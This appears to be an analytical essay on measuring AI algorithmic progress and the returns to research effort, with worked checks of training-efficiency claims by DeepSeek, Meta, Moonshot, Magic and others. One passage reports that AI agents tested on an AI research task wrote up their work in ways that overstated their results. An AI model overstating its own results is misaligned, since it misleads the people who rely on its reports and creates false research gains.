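As compute grows, developers have to retest their methods on larger models. They then have a reason to drop a method whose gain disappears, and they are more likely to notice one whose gain grows. Hardt describes how image researchers routinely looked for promising designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and then scaled them up to ImageNet. Later checks found that popular networks ranked in largely the same order on both datasets, so many of the small-scale gains survived.

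In language modelling, the advantage of new optimizers shrinks with scale while the Transformer's advantage grows, so testing at larger scale can help show which gains last. No comparison shows that fields with growing compute accumulate more gains for this reason. Growing compute isn't necessary for gains either, since Koch and colleagues measured a 50x speedup from better solvers on a single computer.

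Language-model pretraining is the hardest case for Donoho's theory, because it advanced quickly while leading developers kept much of their work secret. A large developer may reproduce most of the conditions in his theory internally. Its researchers share code and data, judge methods by the same precise measure, and a false gain leaves them with a worse model or a wasted training run. They also don't have to present an improvement as new, so they have reason to tune old methods. Outsiders can't check how well these internal comparisons work, and the developers also drew on public research, including the Transformer. The case shows that a field can advance without publishing everything, but it provides little evidence about whether developers could have advanced without easy reruns and fair baselines inside the company.

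### Signs to look for in an unfamiliar field

The first two signs have the best support because they are based on comparisons of the same methods under different conditions. The last sign has the least support.

- **Results from neutral testers.** Find papers that compare two methods whose authors invented neither. If the newer method wins only about half the time, there has probably been little progress, whatever the introducing papers report.
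- **The history of an old method's score.** If its reported score on a fixed test keeps improving, people are still tuning it. If every paper copies the same figure, or if different papers report very different figures, the baseline is probably weak.
- **A reward for tuning old methods.** Check whether a contestant can win, or a researcher can publish, with a better-tuned version of an existing method.
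- **Gains compared with noise.** A lead of less than about twice the standard deviation between runs is what luck alone would produce after 20 attempts. If papers don't report the variation between runs or the number of variants tried, small gains deserve little weight.
- **Survival outside the original paper.** Look for methods that remain in use several years later, in larger systems and among people who would lose money if they failed. Popularity alone is not enough, since users may simply prefer convenient software.

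## Counting research effort when many published gains are false

Algorithmic progress will continue at its current rate only if the research behind it continues. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds every year. If the same number of researchers can sustain this, a forecaster can extend the trend. If it takes twice as many researchers each year, the trend will slow once companies can no longer hire that fast. To tell these cases apart, forecasters need a measure of research input, and they often count papers or authors. Many of those papers report false gains, so forecasters have to decide whether to include them in the count.

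### Research productivity and returns to effort

Economists met this problem first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues split economic growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

They found that research effort was rising substantially in many parts of the economy while research productivity fell sharply. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that US total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Research input therefore grew almost thirtyfold over the period. If productivity growth had held steady, each researcher would have contributed about a thirtieth as much to it at the end as at the start.

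In a short review of the evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy finds considerable agreement about what the data show but intense debate about what they mean. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity in agriculture and most other sectors. But they deny that this is evidence that researchers have become less productive, and they doubt that models comparing the two can show whether ideas are becoming harder to find.

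Research productivity can fall even if additional research pays off well. The returns to research effort, r, compare two growth rates:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

If r is 1, doubling the research effort eventually doubles efficiency. If r is 2, it quadruples efficiency. The American figures give an r of 0.27. Now suppose that the efficiency of AI training triples every year while the number of papers doubles. Research productivity halves each year, because twice as many papers produce the same annual gain, but r is 1.6. (Growth rates here and below are logarithmic, so tripling counts as ln 3 = 1.10 and doubling as ln 2 = 0.69.)

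The ratio comes from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is efficiency, I is research input, and the left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as efficiency rises. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time, and θ is a constant. If efficiency and input both grow at steady rates, the left side is constant, so the right side must be too. Then λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so r is λ/β.

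### Why forecasters care whether r is above 1

If AI systems did all AI research, better algorithms would increase research input. If an AI system needs half as much computation to do the same work, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Research input, I, is then proportional to efficiency, A, and the growth rate in Jones's formula becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If r is below 1, progress slows.

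For example, let λ be 1 and suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months:

| r | Months for each of the first four doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8, 6.2, 4.8, 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 0.8 | 8, 9.5, 11.3, 13.5 |

With an r of 1.6, an endless series of doublings would take only 35 months in total, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency within three years. Forecasters call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion because it needs no additional hardware. The infinite result is a fault of the formula, which, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

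The threshold also applies only loosely to training efficiency. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that the argument concerns the computation needed to run AI systems, since that determines how many copies can do research. Estimates of algorithmic progress mostly concern the computation needed to train them. Ho and Whitfill note that the argument carries over to training efficiency only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective training compute. An r of 1.1 or 0.9 for training is therefore too close to the threshold to be conclusive.

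### What Epoch AI's researchers counted

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. They had the best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers continually propose small changes. Volunteers' computers test each change by playing games. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as their measure of research input. To measure results, they took the gains in playing strength between successive versions and converted them into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement.

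This choice avoids both problems with false gains. A change that fails its test still counts as effort but adds nothing to the program's measured strength, and the calculation doesn't use developers' claims about their changes.

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by counting the different people who had published papers on the subject, using OpenAlex, a database that labels papers by topic.

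| Field | Input counted | Growth of input per year | r | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 23% | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 64% | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 46% | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 8% | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 7% | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | 1.51 |

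The ranges are 90% intervals. The growth rates for authors follow from dividing each field's rate of progress by its simple ratio.

For chess, the simple ratio is almost three times the more careful estimate. Part of the reason is that efficiency depends on all the research done so far, and in a young project the accumulated total grows faster than the annual amount. If the number of daily tests grew by 23% a year from the day a project began, the accumulated total would grow by an average of about 38% a year over the ten years after the first. Dividing by 23% instead of 38% would therefore make r too high. The simple ratio is good enough to show the direction of a bias, but it is not reliable enough to show whether r is above or below 1.

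The SAT solvers have a high r mainly because the number of authors hardly grew. Their rate of progress is also rough, because nobody had measured it directly. Fichte and colleagues had found that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this finding with the traditional doubling of hardware performance every two years, and assumed that solvers had doubled in efficiency at the same pace.

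How narrowly researchers define a field can matter as much as data quality. Erdil and colleagues counted vision authors only if OpenAlex had labelled their papers as both computer vision and deep learning. Few people worked on both in 2012, so the count could grow very quickly. A count of everyone in computer vision would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. Neither definition is clearly right, because older vision research also helped the people who built deep networks.

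Erdil and colleagues had to start from assumptions about the likely values of λ and β for the four fields with only one average rate each. Those assumptions allowed r to lie almost anywhere between 0.03 and 37. Adding a single growth rate narrowed the range greatly, but one rate isn't enough to test whether the formula fits the field at all. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the chess result. It describes the overall evidence for a software singularity, its name for the same kind of explosion, as inconclusive.

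With enough data, researchers can test whether their measure of input has any effect on progress. The number of chess tests was significantly related to progress (p = 0.004), although volunteers may give more computing time when the program is already improving quickly. From the American productivity figures, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of about 0.25, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32, but could not rule out that the measured research input had no influence on productivity (p = 0.13). Bloom and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by considering many more cases than they published and dropping those for which they could not find a research series that matched the results.

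### False gains as effort and as results

A team that spends six months on a method that turns out to be useless has still done six months of research. If a forecaster counts papers to measure effort, the team's paper belongs in the count even if its baseline was weak. False gains matter to such a count only if the effort behind an average paper changes:

growth of effort = growth of papers + growth of effort per paper

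Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers one year and 2,000 the next, and each paper takes the same effort. Total effort has doubled, as the paper count shows. If 80% of the papers report false gains in the first year and 90% in the second, a forecaster who excludes those papers will count 200 in each year and wrongly conclude that effort did not grow.

The same count is a poor measure of results. In academic search, a count of papers from 1998 to 2008 would suggest a productive field, although the best scores barely changed. If the count instead measures effort and the scores measure results, the estimated returns to research are close to zero. Patents cause similar confusion because economists have used them to measure both effort and results.

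False gains can inflate estimates of r even if their share of all gains never changes. Suppose weak baselines make half of every year's reported gain, on a logarithmic scale, false. The estimated growth rate of efficiency is then twice the true rate, and the estimate of r is doubled too. Research productivity is exaggerated by the same factor every year, so the conclusion that it is falling is unaffected.

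To see how the two errors interact, assume again that efficiency triples every year and the number of papers doubles. All the figures in this table are assumptions:

| Assumption | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gains real, effort per paper constant | 1.10 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| Effort per paper halves over four years | 1.10 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| Effort per paper doubles over four years | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.3 |
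| Half the logarithmic gain is false | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| Half the gain is false and effort per paper halves | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.1 |

Halving the effort per paper over four years lowers the growth rate of effort by 0.17 a year, which raises r because less research achieved the same progress. Removing the false half of the gain leaves efficiency growing 1.73x a year instead of 3x, which lowers r. The two corrections partly cancel, so a forecaster who makes only one could end up further from the truth than by making neither.

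The third row is plausible too. Experiments on larger models take more computation, and a team that tunes its baselines properly has to do more work for each paper. If a field raised its standards in this way, its count of reported gains might fall while its effort stayed the same and its real progress improved.

In the example with constant effort per paper, r falls to 1 if 37% of the logarithmic gain is false. If effort per paper has halved, 53% would have to be false for r to fall to 1. Both figures matter only for a claim-based rate of progress, because a level-based rate doesn't use the papers' claims.

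Disagreement about the rate of progress can change r as much as these errors do. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho credits Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that published estimates of r assumed progress of only 3x a year. Ho now guesses about 10x a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. If research input still grows at 0.69, moving from 3x to 10x raises r from 1.6 to 3.3.

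Ho nevertheless became more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, because some of that progress may come from larger training runs rather than research. In the usual models, all of it comes from researchers' work. Davidson's calculation at constant compute would remove the part that came from buying more chips.

### Paper counts in 2026

AI tools have made effort per paper much less stable. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363. Submissions grew by about 10% a year over the first eight years and by 40% a year over the next two.

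Boboris, writing for arXiv, also reports that monthly submissions per author have risen sharply across open repositories. This is the clearest sign that people now spend less time on each paper, since authors are unlikely to be working twice as many hours. How fast anyone could produce separate papers used to have a practical limit, which may no longer hold now that people use AI tools.

The change is greatest in artificial intelligence. Avasthi (2026), in a post criticising arXiv's response, says that submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. If total research effort in that category had doubled, effort per submission would have fallen to less than a third of its earlier level. Some of the growth may also come from authors choosing the AI label for work they would once have placed elsewhere. 闻乐 (2026) reports in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that arXiv has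 also complained of "salami papers", in which authors split one study into several, raising the count without doing any more research.

Research input per paper may not have fallen if the work that AI does counts as input. A model in which AI will eventually do all the research has to count that work already. If a researcher spends 50 hours on a paper that once took 200, and AI agents do the rest, human effort per paper has fallen by three quarters, but total effort may have changed very little. To measure total effort, a forecaster would need to know how much computation the agents used and how useful their work was compared with a person's.

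Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how useful agents are for inventing new methods by asking them to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but already knowing about the human method gave them an advantage.

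Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The companion post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most earlier tests used narrow tasks whose success is easy to check, and that AI research involves much more. The sample is small, with only two papers and one training method, and newer models may do better.

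These experiments consumed research input, since somebody paid for computation that was then unavailable for other work. An overstated write-up from such an agent is also a false gain. If researchers publish more work of this kind, counting papers will overstate the growth of human effort, which makes r too low. Adding up the gains those papers claim will overstate progress, which makes r too high. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

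arXiv has since changed its rules, which complicates any comparison over time. From 1 October 2026, a person may submit only two papers a month, and rejected papers count. arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to every author. Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

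One month is too short to judge the cap's effect. The cap could lead researchers to combine small papers into larger ones, raising the effort per paper, or to post their work elsewhere, lowering the count. Erdil and colleagues warn of the same problem with patent counts, which can change with the law even if research does not. A forecaster who uses arXiv submissions after September 2026 should treat them as a new series.

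### Authors, staff, spending and experiment compute

Ho and Whitfill first estimated r for language models by counting papers labelled with both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate was above 1, but the count left out relevant research in neighbouring fields, such as the work on residual connections in computer vision. Adding every vision paper would not solve this, since most have no bearing on language models. Ho and Whitfill then tried to avoid paper counts by using data on OpenAI's staff and computing.

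For their second estimate, Ho and Whitfill used growth rates from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. OpenAI's staff grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.85 a year and its spending on compute at 1.3. To combine the two rates, they assumed that staff and compute each contribute to research in proportion to their share of the budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raised compute's share to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill settled on 67%.

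Research input then grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. With efficiency growing at 1.1, r is 0.96. If AI took over the research while the supply of compute stayed fixed, only the labour part of the input could grow. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates by three. All of them then fall below 1, and this one falls to about 0.3.

This table applies the same growth of efficiency, 3x a year, to several measures of input. The figures for submissions cover September 2024 to September 2026, and those for OpenAI begin in November 2022:

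| Measure of input | Growth per year | Simple r | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arXiv submissions | 0.34 | 3.3 | Changes in effort per paper; most papers have nothing to do with AI |
| arXiv submissions in AI | at least 0.90 | at most 1.2 | Changes in effort per paper; unpublished research |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 1.3 | Compute, AI agents and research outside the company |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 1.3 | 0.8 | Researchers, and research outside the company |
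| OpenAI's staff and compute combined | 1.15 | 1.0 | Research outside the company, and data |

None of these differences comes from a false gain, yet r varies by a factor of four. If a forecaster uses a level-based rate of progress, the choice of input measure probably causes more error than the weak baselines in the papers being counted.

A count of authors is harder to inflate than a count of papers. It doesn't rise when researchers split one study into three papers or use AI tools to write more papers. But it gives a student with one paper the same weight as a full-time researcher, and it leaves out both engineers at private companies who never publish and the growing share of work that AI agents do. Ho and Whitfill see an advantage in counting papers, because productive researchers tend to write more of them. AI tools have weakened that advantage, since a long list of papers may now reflect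 heavy use of agents instead of unusual ability.

Staff numbers at leading companies include employees who do no research and leave out the outside research these companies learn from. Academic research probably grows more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of input and raise r. Ho and Whitfill say outside ideas may be less useful to leading developers because few academics can test them on large models. If so, leaving them out causes less error.

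Spending covers both people and machines, but it rises when prices do. Suppose a company doubles its research budget while the prices of labor and compute both rise by 40%. The budget then buys only 1.43 times as much labor and compute. If efficiency tripled over the same year, using the budget directly would give an r of 1.6, and adjusting for prices would raise it to 3.1. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for prices by dividing American research spending by the earnings of college-educated men. Even that correction may be too small, because the additional people a growing field hires may be less productive than those already there.

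Experiment compute includes failed experiments, just as the chess data did, and a company can measure it precisely. It doesn't reflect the quality of the ideas being tested, since a badly designed test of a useless method can use as much computation as a good experiment. Outsiders also have difficulty obtaining the data. Ho and Whitfill had OpenAI's annual spending on compute, which also covers uses other than experiments, and they could not find out how much computation academic researchers had used.

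When research effort combines people and compute, it is also uncertain how far one can replace the other. Ho and Whitfill report that a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu gave opposite answers depending on one assumption. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, more people can make up for less compute. If they have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, research needs both people and compute, so compute limits progress however many AI researchers a company runs, and an r above 1 no longer implies an intelligence explosion.

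Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical analysis of existing data will not resolve this, and propose experiments instead. For example, a company could randomly assign different compute budgets to groups of researchers and measure how much each group improved its algorithms. The experimenters would know the input to every project, including those that failed, and could compare all the results with one well-tuned baseline.

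## Checking a developer's claim of a training-efficiency breakthrough

Until companies run such experiments, most news about efficiency will come from developers announcing that a new model matches an older one with a fraction of the compute. A reader can check an announcement of this kind with five questions:

1. What did the developer count? The figure may cover only the final training run, or also experiments, generated data and larger models used as teachers.
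2. Which model was the baseline, and was it good for its time?
3. Did the models match on tests that the developer did not choose?
4. How much compute did the comparison use, and how far did the developer extrapolate from it?
5. What can outsiders rerun?

It is best to start by checking what the developer counted, because a claim about dollars or chips may not be about training compute.

### What DeepSeek counted

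In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model comparable to the leading closed ones for $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the compute. The model has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts design, uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the approximation C ≈ 6ND gives

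6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The total is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a third of the chip's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic (about 9.9 × 10¹⁴). A result above the peak would have shown that something was wrong. For example, mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation gives a rate six times the peak.

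A third of the peak is a plausible speed. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip for a much larger training run, which also used faster 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's follow-up paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the reported figure for pretraining.

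The follow-up paper also gives two measured speeds per chip, 385 and 432 trillion operations a second. The lower figure counts half of the attention calculation, in which the model relates tokens to one another, and the higher figure counts all of it. The difference, 47 trillion, is therefore half of the attention work. The 6ND approximation leaves attention out, so it should give about 385 − 47 = 338 trillion. Applied to the reported number of tokens a day, it gives 342 trillion. All these figures come from DeepSeek, but inventing a set that agreed so closely would have taken some care.

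The arithmetic supports $5.6 million as the cost of the final training run, but the figure is often misread as the cost of developing such a model. According to DeepSeek's report, it excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". For instance, DeepSeek's engineers first tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. DeepSeek has not published the final run's share of all the computing behind the model, but if it were a fifth, all that computing would have cost about $28 million.

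Leaving out research does not bias a compute-equivalent gain if the baseline's research is left out too, as it usually is in level-based estimates.

The dollar cost of training also depends on how fast the chips run. If DeepSeek's chips had run at 20% of their peak speed, the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $9.2 million. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic and its methods for overlapping computation with communication saved chip-hours without reducing the number of operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists both chip utilization and lower-precision arithmetic as sources of double counting. If a company adapts its training to new chips that support lower precision and calls the 1.3x saving algorithmic progress, a forecaster who has already counted the chips' higher peak speed will count that saving twice.

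### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation raises the same question of what to count. A small model (the student) learns from a larger model's outputs, which take far more compute to produce than ordinary text takes to collect.

DistilBERT took only about 3% of the training compute of its teacher, BERT, but how much that saves depends on how many students share the teacher. This calculation ignores the cost of running the teacher to produce its outputs:

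| Share of BERT's compute charged to DistilBERT | Total, relative to BERT | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 33x |
| One hundredth | 4% | 25x |
| One tenth | 13% | 7.7x |
| All of it | 103% | none |

The first row applies to a company that already has the teacher model and wants a cheaper one. The last row applies to a forecaster estimating when someone could first reach a new capability, because no teacher with that capability exists yet. Most disputes over distillation come from using the figure for one of these questions to answer the other.

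Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, shows how large the difference can be. It uses 17 billion parameters per token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes on the models. Its own training therefore took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Maverick also learned from the predictions of Llama 4 Behemoth, which uses 288 billion parameters per token.

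Running a model forward over a text takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it. Producing Behemoth's predictions for 22 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times as much as Maverick's whole training. Meta avoided most of this computation by reusing predictions Behemoth made during its own training, and ran it separately only on new data. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Meta's full data mixture, its training took 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Including this teacher model's training then raises Maverick's compute from 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 24-fold difference.

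During post-training, DeepSeek also transferred reasoning ability to DeepSeek-V3 from one of its R1 models. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training, worth $10,000, can hardly include the cost of developing that R1 model. The omission matters less here because the base model was strong before post-training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also proposes distillation as the main reason the compute needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen about 3x a year. As the best models improve, so do the small models trained on their outputs. If this is right, the rate of decline depends on somebody continuing to pay for better teacher models.

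### Muse Spark and Moonlight as tests of the baseline

A year after Maverick's release, Meta used it as a baseline in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), which describes nine months of work on the design, optimization and training data of a new series of models. Meta says its new method reaches Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute".

A tenfold gain could accurately describe Meta's own improvement and still overstate the advance over what other developers knew. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the Llama family had received a "middling reaction" from users and on independent rankings. If Meta's best rivals in April 2025 could have matched Maverick with a third of its compute, a factor of 3 in that gain would come from catching up, and only the remaining factor of 3.3 would be new.

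There is some evidence that Maverick was not so weak. When Meta released it, the company reported results comparable to DeepSeek-V3's on reasoning and coding. Maverick used about two thirds as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 if its teacher, Behemoth, is excluded, and about 16 times as much if Behemoth is included. Whether Maverick was an inefficient baseline therefore depends on whether Behemoth's compute should count, and on how far one trusts Meta's choice of tests. Meta also says that Muse Spark is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison. That would answer the objection, but the text of the announcement gives no figure.

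Developers can also choose to train a baseline inefficiently, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with many users. Maverick trained on about 1,300 tokens per active parameter, while the usual recommendation for saving training compute is about 20. Under the scaling formula from the 2022 Chinchilla study, with its published constants, a dense model with Maverick's active size and token count would need about 1.6x as much training compute as a better-proportioned model with the same loss. The extra compute results from a product decision, so removing it shouldn't count as a gain from a new method. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so the correction for it could be different. Meta could have avoided the problem by training small models with both the old and new methods, but its description doesn't make clear whether it did.

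Moonshot used a better control in 2025. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, trained a model called Moonlight with the Muon optimizer. They also trained a twin with AdamW and otherwise identical settings. This table compares both after 1.2 trillion tokens with a DeepSeek model of the same design, trained on 1.33 trillion tokens:

| Test | DeepSeek's model (AdamW) | Moonlight's twin (AdamW) | Moonlight (Muon) |
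|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.3 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 41.4 | 45.3 | 43.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8 | 29.3 | 37.2 |
| MATH | 10.7 | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Muon accounted for 0.2 points of the 7.1-point gain on MMLU. The twin, trained with AdamW, gained the other 6.9 points without Muon, probably because of better data. Without the twin, Moonshot could have credited Muon with the whole gain. Muon did better than AdamW on 10 of the 11 tests run on both models, with its largest gain in programming.

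Even this comparison has a weakness, because Liu and colleagues tested the models about a fifth of the way through a longer schedule, before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum. Wen and colleagues had seen the ranking of optimizers change as the learning rate fell.

### Tests chosen by someone else

A developer who picks the tests can pick ones that resemble its training data, even without meaning to. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published in September, makes one of the largest recent claims. Magic, a company building coding agents, says that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer FLOP. It measured bits per byte, a version of pretraining loss that allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. From its own scaling curve, Magic calculated how much less compute it needed to match each of four openly available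 models:

| Baseline | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29x | 24x | 72x |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48x | 45x | 127x |
| Kimi K2 | 31x | 41x | 58x |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47x | 35x | 15x |

Magic compared its models with strong recent models from other companies, which is better than using its own old model as the baseline. The comparison also needs little extrapolation, because one of Magic's runs matched DeepSeek V4 Pro on the code test, at 0.202 bits per byte. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, and it beat all four baselines on all three tests.

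The size of the gain is less certain. It ranges from 15x to 127x, and the ranking of the baselines changes between tests. Nemotron 3 Ultra is the hardest of the four to beat on mathematics and nearly the easiest on code. Differences in the developers' mixtures of training text would produce this pattern. Magic kept the test documents out of its training data, but a model trained mostly on code and mathematics will still predict new code and mathematics well, while a general-purpose model has to use some of its compute to learn other subjects and languages. To tell how much of the gain comes from better methods rather than a narrower focus, someone other than Magic would have to choose the test texts, including some on subjects that Magic had no reason to favour.

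The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) did face a test that its developer had not chosen. Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, published the model in June 2025 and described its design as inspired by the brain. With only 27 million parameters, HRM solved 41% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, keeps other tasks hidden. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden tasks.

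The lower score is not strong evidence that HRM had overfitted to the public tasks, because nobody had calibrated the two sets to be equally difficult, and with 100 tasks the standard error is about 5 points. ARC Prize had expected a score of around 10% or less if HRM had overfitted. The hidden test therefore largely confirmed the result, although it could not show what had produced it.

### The scale of Moonshot's Muon claim

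Moonshot's main claim was that Muon needs only about 52% of AdamW's training compute, a gain of 1.9x. Liu and colleagues based it on five sizes of dense model, from 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They searched for AdamW's best settings and reused those for Muon, after rescaling Muon's steps to match AdamW's in size. This should have favoured AdamW if it favoured either. They then fitted these curves to the losses:

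Muon: L = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

AdamW: L = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

The losses are realistic only if C is measured in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Setting the two losses equal gives Muon a gain of 2.09 × C^(−0.037), which is 2.0x at Moonshot's largest size in this experiment, about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The gain shrinks as compute grows because AdamW's curve is slightly steeper. At DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be 1.4x.

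That extrapolation is imprecise. Liu and colleagues rounded the exponents to three decimal places, and the rounding alone would allow a saving of anywhere from about 1.2x to 1.7x. Still, their curves give no reason to expect a constant twofold saving in the largest training runs.

Other tests of Muon range from fully confirming the claimed gain to finding a much smaller one. *Muon* (2025), a small study of Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, found that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that it needed 10–15% fewer tokens, a gain of 1.1x to 1.2x, and that the advantage held or grew with larger batches. That gain is close to the one found by Wen and colleagues, who tuned AdamW more thoroughly than most.

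*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. These runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, more than a hundred times as much as Moonshot's largest scaling experiment. Muon matched or outperformed AdamW at the original batch size. It continued to improve with larger batches, while AdamW did not. A company that wants to spread training over more chips may therefore gain more from Muon than a comparison at one small batch size suggests.

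The unit of measurement can even reverse the result. In *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, on two language models and two image classifiers. Measured by training time instead, AdamW led on language, because Muon's calculations took up more than half of the time. According to Liu and colleagues, an optimizer's calculations in large-scale training take only 1–3% as long as the rest of a step. Muon's extra work per step is the same however many tokens the step contains, so it matters much less when batches are large.

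Several developers have since adopted Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. Their developers had money at stake, so their choice is good evidence that Muon helps in large runs. But it gives little indication of how large the gain is, since even a 15% saving on a training run that costs millions of dollars would be reason enough to switch.

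### What outsiders can rerun

Sapient had published HRM's code, and a full test on the hidden tasks cost $148.50, so ARC Prize could investigate where the score came from. Its researchers replaced the two-part network with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and left everything else unchanged. Without tuning, the Transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. HRM's design may not explain the remaining gap either, since HRM uses more compute than a Transformer with the same number of parameters.

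Most of the performance came from parts of the method that had attracted less attention. HRM feeds its answer back into the network and refines it several times. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Sapient had trained HRM on 560 other tasks and on the worked examples from the evaluation tasks, but not on those tasks' test answers. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other tasks from the training data, the model still solved 31%. It had learned mainly from examples of the puzzles it would face, and it can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

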